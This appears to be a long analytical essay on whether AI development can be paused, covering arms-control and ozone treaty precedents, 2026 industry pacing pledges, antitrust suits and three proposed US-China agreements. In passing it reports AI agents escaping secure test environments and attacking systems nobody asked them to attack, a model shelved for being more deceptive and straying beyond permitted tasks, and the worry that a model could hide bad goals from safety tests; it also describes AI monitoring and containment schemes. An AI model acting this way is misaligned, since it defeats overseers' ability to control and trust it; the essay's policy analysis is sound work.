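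Coe and Vaynman's theory fits these cases well, but there are only a handful of them, and Coe and Vaynman chose them. The arms races involved account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem arises in important places, though it did not necessarily cause that much spending. Domestic politics also matters. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that upheavals such as a change of leader can open the way to agreements between adversaries, including ones with intensive verification. The INF Treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

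### Making it pay to join

Detecting a treaty violation achieves nothing unless someone acts on it, and states have no common government to do so. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asks which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. Using two models, Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such agreements can usually do little.

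*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows why with an example. Each of 100 countries can keep polluting, which is worth 5 to itself, or stop, which is worth 2 to every country, including itself. If all of them stopped, each would get 200, but a self-enforcing agreement would have just three members. With three members, each gets 6. If one left, the other two would go back to polluting, because that is worth 5 to each of them and staying in would be worth only 4. The country that left would then also get 5, so it does better by staying. With four members, each gets 8, but one that left would get 11, with 5 from its own polluting and 6 from the three that still stopped.

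A ban on trade with outsiders can change this. Suppose that members may trade only with members, outsiders only with outsiders, and that each trading partner is worth 0.1. A country loses 3 on balance by stopping pollution. Once 65 of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins has 65 partners instead of 34. The extra trade is worth 3.1, so it joins, and so does everyone else. With 64 members the extra trade is worth only 2.9, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has a tipping point. To protect early members in case too few others join, it can take effect only when enough countries have signed.

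The Montreal Protocol used this design. Its members agreed to ban trade with non-members in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in products containing them. The threat was enough, and they never had to impose the ban, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Poorer countries initially had easier limits, and a fund paid their costs of complying. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. India, which had been planning to make more CFCs, resisted at first but eventually joined, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the end of CFC production to 1995 in rich countries and 2010 worldwide. Air measurements later revealed some illegal production, much of it in eastern China, and emissions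 fell again after the discovery.

Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. A country that exceeded its Kyoto target by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could insist on a looser target for that period, or exceed its target again. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, and its government gave up on meeting it.

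Ozone was also an easier problem than most. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists an easily understood danger (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement, available substitutes, and benefits large enough that some influential countries had reason to act alone. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the replacements.

Barrett warns that threats to ban trade become less believable as they become more severe, and that blunt sanctions behind an unfair agreement could start a trade war. Barrett and Dannenberg used a laboratory game to test linking trade to the common good. When any one player could impose the link, groups tried it more often but coordinated less reliably. When the link required a large enough majority, groups tried it less often, succeeded more often and did better overall. A trade ban designed to get countries to join an agreement is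 also a form of coercion, as the title of their paper acknowledges. An AI pause that relied on such a ban would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that parties join freely, even if nobody ever imposed the ban.

### How AI differs

Frontier AI is worth far more commercially than anything these agreements stopped. A company that gave up CFCs could sell a substitute, but an AI company that stops improving its models has only its existing ones to sell. The civilian benefits also make governments reluctant to impose limits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for arms control, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

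Software is also harder to remove than hardware. Inspectors could count missiles and watch the gate of the factory that made them. A trained model is a set of files, and destroying one copy does not prove that no others exist. A pause would therefore have to focus on preventing new models. Finke argues that it would also have to start with binding restrictions, because AI moves too fast to add them later, as countries did for ozone. They signed a convention on ozone research in 1985 and added binding limits two years later.

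Other differences favour a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that a pause between the two leading powers would have few players and a large shared stake. It would not need a hundred members to be useful. But a small agreement is also fragile, and the test moratorium ended when one member left.

The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated in a few companies, and the largest data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and this kind of dual use defeated limits on aircraft in the 1920s. Verifying a pause depends largely on whether inspectors can tell those uses apart without seeing too much else.

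The military value of frontier AI is unclear, which probably makes agreement harder. In the INF talks, each side knew what its missiles could do and could work out what it was giving up, whereas a government that pauses AI has to guess what it is giving up. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring needed rises with the gain from cheating, so a government that expects AI to be decisive will demand more intrusive inspection than one that doesn't. Rivals can also disagree about what a weapon is worth. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union went on to expand its programme.

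### Two readings of the record

The Americans and Soviets reached arms control agreements in 1972 and 1987 even though they did not trust each other. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF Treaty and others like it with making the rivalry more stable and predictable, though several have since collapsed. Some terms that once looked impossible became acceptable after technical advances such as satellites or better sensors. According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol had done most of its work within 11 years, with nearly every country taking part.

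Sceptics reply that people remember the treaties that succeeded and forget the far more numerous talks that failed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that even when a rival cheats, Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously because it wants to protect the negotiating process. On this view, an open society will keep honouring an AI pause long after a closed one has stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence that a closed state can hide a great deal. The INF Treaty fits the institute's claim about Washington less well, because the United States left it over a Russian breach, though it took five years to do so.

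Rivals have never halted a technology that was improving quickly, earning large profits and possibly decisive in war, so the sceptics are right that an AI pause has no full precedent. They have given up profitable products when substitutes were available, and weapons when they could watch each other closely enough. But the record does not support the claim that rivals must trust each other to cooperate. The agreements that lasted mostly limited things others could observe, or put those who stayed out at a disadvantage.

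A pause among companies alone would have no inspectors with legal powers and no trade ban to enforce it. It would most resemble the biologists' moratorium of 1974, but without a public agency that funded most of the work and could stop funding anyone who ignored the rules.

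## Can companies slow down together without being ordered to?

In 1974, biologists stopped their riskiest experiments because respected colleagues asked them to. In 2026, people inside the AI industry tried something similar. On one day in September, four leaders of rival companies publicly backed slower development. By December, several companies had slowed some of their own work, but no two had announced an agreement to stop or delay anything.

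### From a staff letter to a public promise

The attempt began in July with *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request for US government help in developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had just over 1,100 signatures when it came out, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, and more people signed later. The many senior signatories included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Amodei. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down. Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman added a comment that laboratories should start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

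Amodei's essay of 12 September came closer to a plan. Besides the faster progress that came from AI building AI, Amodei gave as a motive the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
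3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needs to be paced. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed to be worked out. None named a speed or a date. Altman later explained that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work and monitoring take resources.

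Other executives refused. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed, since it could be liable for harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the campaign was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern.

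Sacks identified a real gap between what the executives said and what they had committed to do. But a company that really wanted everyone to slow down might still keep going until the others slowed down, as firms do in the assurance game. To close the gap, the companies would need to agree on when to stop.

### A scheme for pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how companies could coordinate a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

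If one company's failed test halts everyone, the company that reports the failure doesn't fall behind, as it would if it stopped alone. But a company in second place could deliberately fail a test to halt the leader, and a company with a comfortable lead might prefer not to test too hard.

*Coordinated Pausing* considers four ways to get developers to pause. The loosest relies on public pressure on each developer. Developers could instead agree collectively to pause under stated conditions, or hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. The last version makes both the tests and the pauses a legal duty. A shared auditor looks like the best voluntary option, because no company then decides how thoroughly to test its own model. But it also requires companies to make commitments to one another, and the paper singles out antitrust law as an obstacle to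 that.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly in public on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, including its remark about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories had given that pressure as a reason for government help.

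The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between competitors. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case is probably weakest on whether the companies made an agreement at all. Three executives praised an essay and one of them said the details were still to come, which falls short of a deal. An agreement of the kind *Coordinated Pausing* describes, with written conditions and a shared auditor, would be much easier to prove.

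A safety motive might not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that a trade association could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would want to make a similar argument, that competing on speed leads to unsafe AI.

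Felstead has argued for changing antitrust policy. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argues that joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from cooperation that plainly helps the public. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them.

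Critics reply that an antitrust exemption would shield a cartel. A few companies that agreed to improve their products more slowly could spend far less on training while charging the same subscription prices. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, takes the danger of AI seriously but opposes the deal, saying that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between profit-seeking companies control its safety. This objection is much stronger against an agreement on speed than against sharing test results, because customers lose nothing when a company tells its rivals about a dangerous flaw, but have to wait for the next model when companies agree to delay it. Outsiders would also need some way to tell whether a delay was for safety or for profit.

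Congress could therefore pass a narrow exemption that lets companies agree on safety tests and on pauses after a failed test, with officials present and an expiry date, while leaving agreements on prices illegal. The exemption would probably have to come from Congress, because a Justice Department promise not to sue would not stop lawsuits by subscribers, who brought the September case.

A second lawsuit seeks nearly the opposite, a block on further development of the most advanced models. Non-profit groups including Public Citizen filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

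Both sets of plaintiffs could win without contradiction. The companies would then have to stop under a court order, but would still be forbidden to arrange a stop among themselves. An order covering all five companies would remove each one's fear that the other four will race ahead. But the stop would be compulsory, and the order would not bind a developer outside the court's jurisdiction.

### What the companies did separately

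The companies made changes in the autumn, most of which required no agreement with a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to **embedded evaluators**, outside specialists with offices, access badges and company laptops. In Amodei's plan, the evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by the end of November.

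On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the **White House Accord on Super Intelligence**. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
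2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

None of the four layers limits speed, so a company with excellent controls could train its next model as fast as it liked. That may be why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

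Some companies have paused training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

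OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI had applied its own standard at some commercial cost, but nothing obliged its rivals to pause too. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, OpenAI would have told its rivals about the failure, and they would have stopped related work until someone understood it.

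On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced two steps that Anthropic would take without a law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft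 and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary.

Still, Amodei does not support a full pause. The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and Amodei believes it can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

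### How much time do these steps buy?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Six of those would total 12 to 18 months.

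Both totals are generous, as Häggström acknowledges, because they assume that progress stops during each wait. Under Anthropic's rule, researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs only

w(1 − 1/s) days

of research at the new speed. For a new model that doubles the speed, a 14-day wait costs seven days, and six such waits cost six weeks. The longer waits that Amodei proposes for the law would add six to nine months over six generations. If a new model made research only a quarter faster, the 14-day wait would cost less than three days. The rule therefore bites hardest when a new model is a big leap, which is when a delay is most useful, but even then 14 days is very little. Amodei calls it an experiment and a "first small step".

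The pretraining delay is a larger concession. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is harder to establish whether the delay set Anthropic back by six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its compute for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's training plans could settle the question by publishing what the company had scheduled before it announced the delay.

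Häggström's deeper, moral objection is that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Häggström therefore sides with those who want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Another commenter on the LessWrong post gives the best short defence of Anthropic's refusal. If Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds advanced AI first, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, then by its own estimate stopping alone lowers the odds of a good outcome.

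That is true only if the others carry on. Suppose a general pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that stopping alone has a probability p of bringing one about. Stopping is then the better bet if

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80,

which means p must exceed about 57%. Few people would put the chance that high when Meta has already rejected a coordinated slowdown. But the answer depends heavily on Anthropic's confidence in itself. If it thought its own chance of success was only 65%, p would need to exceed just 14%. Every company in the race has a motive to believe that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right.

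Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related criticism of Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by example. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". On that view, Anthropic's example also draws rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, while the safety measures it encourages won't be enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

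### Who checks the promises?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that a company can supervise itself even with good intentions. He accepts that Amodei sincerely worries about AI but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Amodei's worry wasn't strong enough to make Anthropic postpone its stock market listing, which went ahead in November. OpenAI did postpone its listing, and Altman cited safety as the reason.

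The charge of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. A leading company benefits when the law makes its competitors adopt practices it already follows, but it gets no obvious benefit from delaying its own next model while they continue. Karpf wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept restraints that don't also slow its rivals.

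Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that misbehaves. Evaluators at an AI company are there only with its permission. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them will apply for jobs at the company. If the company's own investors pay them well, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

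METR, the evaluation group that Amodei named as a suitable candidate, has since provided some evidence in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

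A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published that. METR also changed its view of the monitoring after reading material that outsiders could not see, which shows why access matters. But METR could only publish its opinion, not make Anthropic improve its monitoring or hold back a model, and Karpf quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The finding is also awkward for Anthropic because the company relies on its own judgement of when to slow down. If low capability is the main reason its models are safe, that protection weakens with every new model, and METR doubts that Anthropic would notice in time.

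Two of the executives who answered Amodei have suggested other checks. Musk would give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they have an incentive to find its faults. They might also be tempted to exaggerate those faults. Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. But that organisation works under a federal regulator, and brokers cannot simply opt out.

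### How far companies can go alone

Companies can hold back a model that fails a test, delay training, improve security, and admit evaluators who are free to publish, all without anyone's permission. In 2026 at least two of them did some of these things, which makes a voluntary pause easier to imagine. But they have not shown that a company will keep waiting once a competitor starts to overtake it. A six-week delay does not test this, because it is shorter than the usual gap between the leading companies.

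A longer delay needs an agreement, and under present law the companies would take a serious legal risk by making one. The government could remove that risk by exempting them, or make an agreement unnecessary by giving them all the same order to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require American companies to limit the pace of frontier development, and that this would take little time to set up. A company that fears its rivals more than it fears regulation might welcome such an order, but the slowdown would no longer be voluntary for the companies.

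Even if American companies agreed perfectly among themselves, Amodei says Chinese projects would pull ahead if the companies slowed down by more than their lead over China. Berkowitz saw no comparable alarm there. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, and a single six-week delay by every American company would use up between 12% and 23% of that. Unless the lead grows, American companies cannot gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for on their own.

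## What would an agreement between states say?

A pause that outlasts the American lead over China needs an agreement between states. Governments have not negotiated one, but researchers have proposed several. The three most useful to compare all depend on the United States and China and would bind companies through national law. They differ mainly on when development should stop: as soon as the agreement takes effect, once AI matches the best human experts, or whenever a model fails a safety test.

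### Stopping at once

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025 and presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It has fifteen articles, many modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and its central provision sets limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
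| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and the largest runs of 2025 probably took more than a hundred times as much. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the ceiling. People could keep using them, because many are freely available and nobody can withdraw them, but the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would rule out large modifications.

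Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient chip designs. Governments would have to stop people from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

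The training limits also depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, every set of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility that the host government had declared and that inspectors could monitor. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of training, but 1,000 would need twelve days, and 100,000 less than three hours.

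An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. A Technical Body under the council runs the inspections and proposes changes to the limits. The head of that body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the agreement for everyone. A small council can act quickly, but other countries in the agreement would be bound by rules they could not block. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, for instance, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

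The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but during those months it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are stricter than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice.

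They do not expect governments to accept all this in one step, so they sketch a path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also start tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
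3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members use the time to work on AI safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They build superintelligence once they know how to do it safely.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. They think that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI as of mid-2025, but that leaders who understood the danger would act.

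If governments wait to accept such burdens until AI is closer to being dangerous, they will have to predict when that will be, which is difficult. Scher and colleagues also point out that once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training is not enough, because governments must control what people do with the model too.

That reply also exposes a weakness in the draft, which concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research just by running. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes, an agreement signed now on the draft's terms would leave in operation models that can help develop their successors. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

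### Stopping at human level

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a later stop. Its Plan A is a scenario, told year by year, in which the American government makes good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow AI down, and Semafor as a call for a temporary pause. It contains both:

- **2029:** The United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together.
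- **Early 2030s:** Companies keep improving their models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
- **2035:** Both countries pause at roughly the level of the top human experts.
- **2040:** Development restarts and leads to superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains the deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Countries would forbid the runaway progress that could follow if AI took over AI research. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Openness and slower progress would let other companies and countries catch up, so no single project would gain an overwhelming lead. Each government would regulate its own companies, without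 a global regulator, and other governments could check what those companies were doing.

During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AIs would work on making more capable systems safe. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post in which a contributor to the plan gives only his own opinions, describes how people would contain AIs they do not yet fully trust. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Around 2040, once researchers were very sure they could trust the AIs, governments would give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so the AIs could refuse orders from someone attempting a coup. People would still make ordinary policy.

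The agreement would reach far beyond AI companies. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and everyone receives a citizens' dividend. The economy grows so fast that countries have to agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, because a difference in growth rates could upset the balance between them. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

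The project delays the pause so that AI can help with the safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade. A billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people might do it in a few years. That is nominally 100 billion researcher-years per calendar year, but much of the work would have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to check the results.

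Astral Codex Ten adds that an agreement would not last forever, because arms control treaties tend to collapse eventually. The project estimates that a party that hid 1.5% of its chips could gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade, and dangerous training will need less and less hardware as technology improves. A long delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. If an agreement is likely to last only a decade or two, humans working alone might not finish their work before it ends. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* contrasts this approach with a complete and permanent pause, which the project calls Plan S.

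But a later pause makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. If the deal failed in 2036, both sides would have human-level AI, and Kokotajlo thinks that continued growth could leave the world with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began. The plan would therefore make new data centres easy to disable or destroy. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's chips, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, where the other side could destroy them with less risk of war. Either method would remove the extra hardware, but companies would still have what they had learned about building human-level AI, and under the plan's rules they would have published it.

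*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal because it explains how governments would see each other's compute and threaten to destroy it, but not how they would decide what to ban. Suppose that in 2033 China wanted to raise the ceiling and the United States did not. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the ceiling would stay where it was because changing it requires both governments to agree. Plan A has no such rule, so the outcome would depend on bargaining power. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* suggests that governments could start with a stopgap deal and write better rules as open research shows which practices are dangerous. This is only a partial answer, because openness would help if the two sides disagreed for lack of evidence, but not if one of them simply wanted to go faster.

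Other objections are political. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when they and the countries that make chips would bargain for exemptions and security guarantees. A commenter on the project's announcement doubts that a government worried enough to make this deal would leave AI in private hands. Another commenter, on the AI Futures Project's blog, reads the plan as the United States giving up some of its lead for several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave the agreement.

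The project estimates a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. The case for the plan is that every alternative looks worse. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match its rules.

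### Stopping when a test fails

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 sets no date for a pause and might never lead to one. It would cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments built them. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined.

Government-backed safety institutes would decide which models to examine by setting a threshold for training compute and revising it as algorithms improved. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number. In the earlier proposals they reviewed, regulation would start at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of those proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but this treaty makes no such exception.

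An institute would test each model above the threshold several times during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check whether the developer protects the model from theft and manages risk properly. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each customer uses. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse, the state would have to make the developer pause.

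The institutes would also have to accept each other's results. Countries are unlikely to let foreigners examine the inside of their best models, so the American institute would probably test American models and a Chinese institute would test Chinese ones. Each government would then rely on its rival's institute to halt one of the rival's leading companies. In early 2025 China did not have an official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

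The main objection is still that the tests are weak. They can miss a danger. Kokotajlo points out that a capable model with bad goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Tests can also raise a false alarm. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who notes that a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice make a biological weapon. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with AI help, and designing practical tests from there.

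Scholefield and colleagues would add the other audits to the tests and let the institutes change their methods. An institute could also require a **safety case**, in which the developer must show that the risk is below an agreed level. Nuclear regulators work this way. The American regulator aims for less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

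The proposal also leaves unclear how sure an institute would have to be. Institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states must pause development when an institute determines that it does. If an institute could not tell, it would not be convinced, but the requirement to pause would not apply. With tests as weak as today's, that could happen often, so a real treaty would have to specify whether development stops or continues after an uncertain result.

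### Which stop is safest?

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
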